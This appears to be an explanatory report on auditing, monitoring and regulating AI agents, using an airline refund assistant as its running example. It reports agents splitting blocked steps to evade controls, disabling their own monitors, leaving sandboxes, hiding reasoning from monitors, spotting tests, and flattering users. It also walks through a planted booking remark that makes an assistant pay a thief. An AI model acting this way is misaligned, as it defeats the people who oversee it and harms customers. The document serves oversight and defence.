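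*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods kept trying when a control blocked it, where earlier models had given up. In one case, the model split up and disguised a blocked step so that no single part would trigger the control. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added trajectory-level monitoring, in which a monitor checks the whole run, as it develops, for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

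The timing of review also changed. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system OpenAI described in March reviewed sessions only after they had ended, so OpenAI could learn from a bad run but could not stop it.

OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model did not always misbehave in the same way during the replays. OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low in severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the agent was allowed to stop, and it failed only because it timed out. An airline that graded incidents this way could rate an attempted €50,000 refund as minor because the payment service was down. The airline should also record what the action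 would have done if it had succeeded.

OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and found that models scoring better on them behaved more safely in use. thezvi objects that a company that patches one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb", because each patch fixes only what someone has already noticed. This objection applies more strongly to the new tests than to the monitor, which can also flag behaviour that nobody has written a test for.

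By October, OpenAI had four layers of monitoring, which it outlines in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026):

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity and flag generously |
| 1 | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls |
| 2 | An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to check evidence |
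| 3 | For sensitive work, software compares the transcript with network logs before alerting a person |

Each layer costs more than the one before but handles fewer cases. Internal coding work and the training runs of the most advanced models skip layer 0 and start at layer 1. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that a random 5% of the activity that layer 0 does not flag also goes to layer 1. If layer 0 never flags a certain type of misbehaviour, each occurrence still has a 5% chance of reaching layer 1. The chance that at least one occurrence reaches layer 1 is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, after 14 occurrences, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. Random sampling therefore works against recurring faults but offers little protection against a single serious one.

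Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident involving Hugging Face, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. The test favoured the monitors, because OpenAI had expanded them in response to that incident. The article also describes a real case in September, which is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the monitors detected a model reaching the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

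In July, however, the monitors' accuracy made no difference because they were not running on the evaluation where the incident began. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found several agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The airline can look for such gaps by comparing independent counts. If the payment service made 412 refunds last week and the reference monitor approved 409, three refunds did not go through the monitor.

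Monitoring whole runs also cannot replace checks on single actions, because the airline may have paid a refund before the monitor has read the run. The airline could use fixed rules to decide ordinary refunds immediately, and hold any refund that follows a refusal until the monitor has read the run. Once staff have seen the fare-change trick, they can also write a rule against it.

### Systems are becoming harder to monitor

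UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, the institute warned that monitorability could decline. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening in the institute's tests of new models, some faster than expected.

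Much of the concern is about the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text is useful because developers mostly reward a model for its final answer and do not directly train the reasoning, so the reasoning may reveal an intention that is not apparent from the answer. In a note in May, Taylor gave a personal view that oversight was "pretty decent", since monitors of this text, or the models' own admissions, usually exposed deliberate misbehaviour. In the same note, Taylor warned that overseers might be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what would come.

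OpenAI tested whether models could change how they wrote their reasoning when asked, over roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. A model that can control its written reasoning can also leave things out of it. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less, and some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls.

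Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed runs where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of these runs when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The agent's explanations may have persuaded the monitor, but OpenAI's system card gives neither the reason nor the number of runs. Other studies have found cases where the reasoning helped. A team that ran the monitor both ways and acted on either alarm would have missed at most 19% of the runs in this simulation, but would have had more false alarms.

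A model that is harder to monitor does not necessarily behave worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the lower count is less reassuring if the monitors rely partly on text that the model can now control. Audits that use test scenarios also have to account for models that recognise when they are being tested. In a November study reported by Exame, OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. The rate ranged by model from 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but only from 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI analysed.

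The airline can still use its own systems to check most of what it needs to know, such as which card received a payment. The decline matters most for questions about the assistant's intent, such as whether it moved the customer to another fare to get around the refusal.

### Four platforms for audits

Auditors do not have to build their own tools. These four are quite different from one another:

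- Inspect is an open-source framework for evaluations from the UK institute, which released it in 2024. In June 2026, UK AISI said that it was also opening up other parts of the software behind its evaluations.
- Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic that has one model probe another.
- Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, helps people search large collections of agent transcripts.
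- Project Moonshot is the part of Singapore's AI Verify toolkit for applications built on language models.

| Platform | What goes in | How it works | What comes out | Live system or test runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Tasks, an agent and a scoring method | Runs the agent on each task, usually in an isolated environment | Scores and a full log of every run | Test runs |
| Petri | Short descriptions of situations to explore | One model plays the user and simulates the tools, and another judges the conversation | Scored transcripts for a person to read | Test runs |
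| Docent | Finished transcripts | A model searches for behaviour that the auditor describes in plain language and groups similar cases | Matching passages and patterns | Records of either |
| Project Moonshot | A connection to a model or application | Runs sets of test questions and attacks | Scores and a report | Test runs |

None of these tools would have stopped the wrong refusal while it was happening. Petri would probably have missed the cause, because a simulated claims tool would not share the real software's fault. Inspect could have found the fault, but only if a tester had thought of a customer who asks before departure and sends the certificate afterwards. Docent might have found it even if nobody suspected it. An auditor could load last month's conversations, search for customers who were told they had asked too late, and check when they sent their first messages. Docent and Petri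 both rely on a model's judgment, so someone has to check a sample of their results by hand.

### Internal, contracted and independent audits

The same tools can support very different audits, depending on who controls the work:

| Audit | Who sets the scope and publishes the result | Usual access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The airline, using staff outside the team that built the assistant | Everything, including personal data | The auditors' employer may not want bad news |
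| Contracted | The airline and the auditor agree on both, and the airline pays | What the contract allows, often under confidentiality | The client can narrow the questions or keep the answers private |
| Independent | The auditor | What the airline offers or a law requires | The auditor may see too little |

In the refund dispute, an outsider who could only chat with the assistant might reproduce the refusal but would not learn its cause. The trace would let her find the fault in step 6, and a test copy of the claims software would let her confirm it by sending a certificate late. To check that the trace was accurate, she would need records that the assistant's operators do not control, such as the chat provider's log.

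Auditors of the most advanced models often depend on what developers choose to give them. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, says that reading the chain of thought, when the developer makes it available, is a primary way to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to use only OpenAI's own models to process full reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also meant that the monitor and the agent came from the same model family and might share weaknesses.

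The UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic published analyses at the same time of the cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 affected real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The institute tested whether better information would have prevented it by editing the model's notes to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. Other researchers with access to the model could repeat this experiment, but they would need access to Anthropic's monitors to check its statement.

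Auditors also vary in how independent they are. Gray Swan, a company that publishes a risk tracker for advanced models, says that it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the company has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Nvidia's models ranked poorly, so there is no sign of favouritism, but readers need to know about the relationship to judge that for themselves.

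### Finding the causes of an incident

An investigator who finds one fault may stop too early. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back to supervision and company practice. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three categories:

| Category | What it covers | In the disputed refund |
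|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to users and tools | The claims software dates a claim from the first document |
| Contextual | The task, the available tools, and the information the agent receives | The flight left within 90 minutes, and the customer had to find the certificate |
| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model told her she had asked too late, although her 14:02 message was in its input |

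System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error, which is the most immediate cause of the harm. "Cognitive" describes what the agent did wrong and does not imply a human-like mind. The categories can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues care less about choosing the right label than about finding possible remedies. Here, the airline could change how the software dates claims, give customers a day to send documents, or have the assistant refer a refusal to staff when the dates conflict. The first change removes the fault, while the third would also catch similar, undiscovered faults.

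Investigators need evidence to test the hypotheses the framework produces. Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. They separate what an incident report should contain from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it. In the refund case, the investigator could rerun steps 7 to 9 with the claim dated 14:02. If the request then went to staff under rule 7, the date caused the refusal.

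Causes inside the model are much harder to confirm. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. If a developer with full access can offer only a hypothesis, an airline that pays to use the model will usually have to settle for knowing that the problem sometimes occurs and build a safeguard around it.

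### What incident collections can show

Public databases collect incidents from many companies, but reporting is voluntary and mostly draws on public information. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases usually lack sensitive details, such as the agent's reasoning, which investigators need to find the cause of an incident.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from the evaluation organisation METR, describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had switched off alerts and removed a monitor, which suggests that METR's conclusion may not hold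 for newer models.

The collection can't show how common such behaviour is. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that reflects how much each company publishes, not how its models compare. Two came anonymously from companies. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed. The severity scores should also be read with some caution, because Claude Opus 4.7 assigned them within each tier and seven of the incidents come from its own system card.

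Collections like this are most useful as a source of test cases. The airline could check whether its own records would have revealed each of the 44. OpenAI added similar material in September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. Disclosure under the framework is voluntary, whereas some laws require reporting.

### Privacy and cost

Full traces help investigators but contain private details, and some customers will object to how long a company keeps them. Users of Claude Fable 5 had to accept that Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days, and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists this among the reasons not to use the model.

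Thirty days may also be too short for a refund dispute. The airline could delete the text of conversations after thirty days but keep structured fields, such as times, versions, amounts and the rule applied, for longer. Those fields would be enough for this dispute if the software had labelled the 14:02 message as a bereavement request. When a customer complains, staff can exempt her trace from deletion until they have settled the case.

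Removing a message from a tamper-evident record would break the chain of fingerprints, so the usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The airline can then delete the text and leave the chain intact. The software should add a random number to the text before it calculates the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could test guesses such as "my father has died" to see which one matches the fingerprint.

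Having a model read text costs much more than storing it. In a conversation with 20 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads everything once at the end processes 10,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole run after every step processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 105,000. Over 10,000 conversations a month, the first monitor processes 100 million tokens and the second about a billion, though providers often charge less for text that a model has already read. The airline could get most of the benefit of rereading after every step by having the monitor read the run before any step that moves money or cancels a seat, and once more at the end.

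## Who is responsible for what, and what do laws and standards require?

An investigation can show why an airline's assistant paid a wrong refund without settling who should have prevented it. If the airline built everything itself, only the airline could be responsible. More often, the airline buys the assistant from one company, which rents the model from another. The airline also connects the assistant to payment software and booking data from several others, and each company involved knows something the rest don't.

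### One wrongful refund, six parties

The model developer trains the model. The system provider combines it with tools and safeguards and sells the result. Suppliers contribute tools or data, the deployer puts the system to use, and the user talks to it. A company can have several of these roles. An airline that builds its own assistant is both system provider and deployer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also distinguishes companies that fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purpose) from those that integrate it into a product. It draws on principles such as who controls a risk, who can foresee it and who benefits.

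Suppose an airline has bought a ready-made assistant whose refund tool accepts any card. A thief obtains Ms Silva's booking reference and uses her travel agency's website to add a remark to the booking, saying that head office has approved a €900 refund to a new card. When Ms Silva asks the assistant about her seat, it reads the remark and sends the €900 to the thief's card.

| Party | Could have known | Could have prevented | Could have recorded |
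|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often planted instructions work on its model | Some such attacks, through training | Test results for each model version |
| System provider | That remarks reach the model and the tool accepts any card | The payment, with a card check in the tool | Every input, tool call and result |
| Payment service (tool supplier) | That this card did not pay for the ticket | The payment, by refusing new cards by default | Both card numbers and the time |
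| Travel agency (data supplier) | Who can write remarks | The false remark, by asking for a login | The author of each remark |
| Airline (deployer) | That its own rules forbid refunds to new cards | The payment, by testing this case before launch | Its refund rules and who approved the launch |
| Ms Silva (user) | That she never asked for a refund | Nothing beforehand | Her own messages and the refund email |

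The system provider, the payment service and the airline could each have stopped the payment with one simple check. The model developer probably knows more about planted instructions than any of them, but better training would only have made the payment less likely. The airline didn't know that the tool didn't enforce its rule that refunds must go to the original card, and the system provider, which knew how the tool worked, didn't know the airline's rules. One sentence in the product's documentation could have exposed the problem.

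Ms Silva probably doesn't need to work out which supplier failed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer. Her airline can try to recover its loss from the suppliers, but success depends on its contracts and on what each company recorded. If the agency did not record who wrote the remark, the thief may be impossible to trace.

### What developers know about the models they use

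Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on models that others have trained. The researchers interviewed 18 developers, surveyed 86 practitioners, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, by the concerns the interviewees had raised.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it, out of 18 | Importance in survey, out of 5 | Share of incidents |
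|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unintended use or overreliance | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Content of fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2% |
| Content of the original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |

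An incident could count under several concerns. Unintended use received the lowest importance score but played a part in almost a third of the incidents, for instance when an employer fired people based solely on an AI system's decision. The public can see a wrong answer but rarely the faulty training record behind it, so the low figures for data do not show that developers worry about it too much. The survey scores are so close together that their order means little.

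Fourteen of the 18 developers interviewed described testing a model's safety, although one did so by asking it a few random questions. Only five described studying safety information about a model before using it, and eight relied on model suppliers to follow good practice. In the survey, poor documentation tied with lack of staff as the most strongly felt difficulty, at 4.26 out of 5. One interviewee said that published test results often don't match the field where a project will use the model. The airline, for example, could infer very little from a good general-knowledge score about how the model would handle a false remark in a booking.

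Information also has to get back to the model developer, but developers did little to gather it. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least common practice in the survey, and 12.8% of respondents never did it.

The sample is small and partly self-selected. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face to get 13 interviews, and found the other five through their own network. The survey respondents came from a paid panel, and nearly half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning. The interviewees may not have built any of the systems in the incident database, so the study can't show that better documentation would have prevented those incidents. But it is good evidence that many developers choose a model without knowing enough about it.

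### Cards, inventories and bills of materials

A model card describes a model's training, test results, intended uses and known limits. A system card does the same for a model together with its tools and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for its ChatGPT agent, for example, reported how often the agent asked for approval. An agent inventory lists the agents an organisation runs and each one's owner and permissions. An AI bill of materials lists a system's components and their versions and suppliers. It extends the software bill of materials, which security teams use to find every product that contains a faulty piece of code.

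| Document | What it might contain for the assistant | How it could help with the wrongful refund |
|---|---|---|
| System card | "The refund tool accepts any card. Remarks from travel agencies reach the model." | Warns the airline before it buys |
| Agent inventory | Refund assistant, owned by the head of payments, may pay refunds up to €1,000 | Shows whom to call and which permissions to withdraw |
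| AI bill of materials | Model version, refund tool 2.3, search index, agency data feed | Finds other products with the same refund tool |

An inventory can also work as a safeguard. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to give every agent its own identity, keep a registry of agents, regularly check it against the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not in it. They also recommend a similar registry for third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions.

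A bill of materials lists the parts but not how they connect. It is also hard to complete when an agent chooses its tools at runtime. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that an agent may call a web service whose operator does not know what kind of system is using it. The airline can at least check its traces each week for services missing from its bill of materials.

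### Capability that does not come from the model

Many rules for the most advanced AI apply to models, on the assumption that training determines most of what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such rules become less effective as more capability comes from elsewhere. They describe three current sources:

- Extra computation while the model works. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
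- Tools and scaffolding, the software that organises a model's steps. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a model a code browser and a debugger, and it became the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
- Restricted assets, such as a government's classified data on software flaws. Outsiders can't measure this gain, but research that Goemans and colleagues cite found that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation.

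Building a scaffold costs far less than training a model, and anyone who learns how a scaffold works can copy it. So a developer testing its model before release can't foresee everything others will build with it. In autumn 2025, for instance, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code.

Goemans and colleagues want model developers to ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, and to retest when new techniques appear. They also propose rules that apply beyond the model itself. Under system governance, a company whose product is much more capable than the underlying model would run its own evaluations and add its own safeguards, especially for products used in coding, cybersecurity or AI research. Entity governance would cover a company's internal reporting and review, and agent governance would cover delegation and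 identity. Under cloud governance, a company that rents out computing power might look for unusual surges in use, although privacy law and customers' contracts may prevent this.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that system governance is difficult in practice because most products built on a model add little to what it can do, and the few that add much are hard to find. The obvious criterion is whether a product outperforms its model, but learning this requires testing, and no regulator could test every product. Regulators could start with products sold for cybersecurity, but they would miss a general-purpose agent that a customer uses for it too.

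Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Big Sleep and similar successes used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that they want to add to the rules for models rather than replace them, and that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as widely available models improve. Their examples show that some gains come from outside the model, but not what share of progress those gains account for, and they call for better measurements. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would share some of its present responsibility with other companies under these proposals. This is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, though it doesn't make the examples wrong.

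System governance of this kind would not cover the airline's assistant, because a refund tool doesn't advance what AI can do. But the tool lets a model move customers' money, so rules against ordinary harm have to consider what a system is allowed to do, even when its abilities are modest.

### What the EU AI Act requires now

The EU AI Act is binding and has separate duties for models and systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The main dates are now:

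| Applies from | Duty | The airline's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and measures to support staff's AI literacy | The airline should train the staff who work with it |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation of general-purpose models | Its provider can obtain information about the model |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, including telling people that they are dealing with AI | Customers must know that they are talking to AI |
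| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that create intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not relevant |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Probably none |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | None |

FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, has urged its members to check whether the transparency duties already apply to them. National authorities also received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026) notes that a country can start enforcement only once it has set up its authority.

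The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model developers to give system providers enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. This duty addresses the weakness that Gao and colleagues found. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. System providers can now report a developer they believe has broken the rules through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). An airline that only uses a finished assistant has to rely on the assistant's provider to complain.

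The duties for high-risk systems cover much of what an engineer would want anyway, including risk management, data governance, logs, accuracy, cybersecurity, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. A refund assistant is probably not high-risk. Customer service is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, and according to the EU's 2026 regulation, a system meant only for user assistance or convenience has no safety function. The Act therefore has very few requirements that affect whether the assistant pays the right refunds. Consumer law and data protection law matter more here.

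If the airline used the same assistant to screen job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, because the European Commission's *Article 25* gives that role to a deployer that puts an existing system to a high-risk purpose. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the airline would have all the duties of a provider but possibly not the documents it needs to fulfil them, so it should read the product's terms before using the assistant this way.

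Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its models, tools and components on what information and help they will give. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models. Under the 2026 regulation, a breach of these duties can lead to a fine, but the duties apply only from the dates set for high-risk systems.

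Schnurr doubts that written agreements will work for agents. An agent that searches the web may use a service that is free but not open-source, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover it, and the agent's provider may have no realistic way to negotiate a contract with the search company. He also warns that suppliers who are unsure of their duties may stop serving high-risk systems, including medical ones. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and such companies would benefit from narrower duties. His point about web services still holds, because it follows from how agents work.

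Agents fit awkwardly into the Act elsewhere too. The 2026 regulation assigns codes to types of AI so that bodies assessing high-risk systems can state which types they are competent to assess. One code covers systems based on general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", but only if no other code covers them. An agent built on a language model could plausibly fall under either.

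If the same company or group built both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office generally supervises the provider. If a different company built the system, national authorities do. National authorities also supervise the airline as deployer in both cases, so a fault that involves both the provider and the airline may involve two regulators.

Providers and deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect serious bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. This helps engineers who test whole systems for fairness. The airline could use such data to check whether the assistant refuses more bereavement claims from one religious group. It would have to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The Act permits this test in some cases but does not require the airline to run it.

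### Guidance and standards that are voluntary

The security agencies' guidance is the most specific about agents. It gives separate advice to developers, vendors and operators, and recommends the hazard analysis method STPA. Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would bar the airline's agent from handling death certificates but let it answer questions about baggage. The agencies also suggest considering solutions other than agents, and the airline might need only a web form that sends bereavement claims to staff.

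Much of the guidance translates directly into tests:

- Start a copy of the agent that is not in the registry. It should get no access to any tool.
- Withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds during a conversation. The next refund request should fail. The agencies describe an attack that succeeds because the system keeps relying on an old approval.
- Have the agent try to delete its own log or give itself another permission. Both attempts should fail.
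- Request a refund that needs approval and let nobody answer. The money should stay where it is.

Other recommendations are much harder to test. The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's "internal reasoning", but a model's written reasoning may leave out what matters.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, with four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and began an initiative on standards for agents in 2026. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI,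 such as policies, roles and internal audits. Independent bodies can certify an organisation against it, but a certificate shows only that the airline has a process for managing AI risks, not that its refund tool checks the card.

| Instrument | Binding? | An engineer could test whether... | Hard to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency | Yes | A new customer learns that she is talking to AI, in every language on offer | Whether she understands what that means |
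| EU AI Act, models | Yes, for model developers | The documentation covers the required items | Whether it gives a "good understanding" of the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | The logs allow staff to reconstruct a decision | Whether accuracy is sufficient, until standards define it |
| Security agencies' guidance | No | An unregistered agent is refused access | Whether staff know enough about AI |
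| Singapore's framework | No | The agent can use only the tools on its list | Whether accountability is "meaningful" |
| NIST's framework | No | The team has measured each risk it identified | Whether it identified the right risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | Internal audits took place | Whether the audits made the system safer |

Standards and guidance that aren't legally binding can still matter in practice. A large customer may demand certification, and a court may ask why a company ignored well-known advice from security agencies.

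### Paperwork and the burden on small firms

Critics worry that frameworks like these reward companies for writing documents. Goemans and colleagues concede that rules for organisations can turn into box-ticking, and that licences may protect established companies from competitors. In the developer study, one interviewee described disclaimers in documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures.

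A requirement is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone if the evidence must come from the running system. An agent registry kept in a spreadsheet may be out of date within a week without anyone noticing. If software refuses access to every agent missing from the registry, an outdated registry soon stops someone's work, and the owner corrects it. Evidence for some duties can't come from a running system. Under the Act's literacy rule, companies now only have to take measures to support staff's knowledge, not guarantee any level of it, so the airline could comply by running a course from which some employees learn nothing.

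The EU weakened that rule partly because of the burden on smaller companies. It has also extended a simpler form of quality management to all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems. Schnurr suggests easing the burden further with official guidance that gives concrete examples but leaves companies free to comply in other ways. The Act already allows the AI Office to publish free model contract terms, which could spare small companies from negotiating each agreement from scratch.

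In Gao and colleagues' study, 74% of surveyed developers agreed that a shortage of money and time was a problem for AI safety, and 83% said the same about staff. But 79% also had trouble interpreting safety policies. One interviewee's company banned "untrusted" software libraries without defining the word, so the developers had to decide for themselves what it meant. A more precise rule might mean less work for these developers. The EU similarly attributes part of the Act's unexpectedly heavy burden to the late arrival of the technical standards that were supposed to explain how to comply.

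Gao and colleagues recommend a checklist of specific actions for each stage of development and a light, partly automated certificate with several levels. They contrast a company they describe as large, which requires encryption before anyone transfers a dataset, with a small team that relies on a verbal agreement to keep sensitive devices in the office. However, their table of interviewees lists both employers as small, so company size may not explain the difference.

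None of this evidence shows whether the rules reduce harm or only create paperwork. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody can compare incidents before and after they take effect, and the survey measured developers' opinions rather than the safety of their products.

A small airline that buys a finished assistant can avoid much of the work by putting a few terms in the contract. The contract should require the provider to list every tool that can move money or reveal personal data, disclose known failures, give notice before changing the model, and let the airline export complete traces. The airline should also get a test version with no access to real money. Its staff can then test, in a few minutes and without an AI specialist, how the assistant responds to a request to refund a ticket to a new card.
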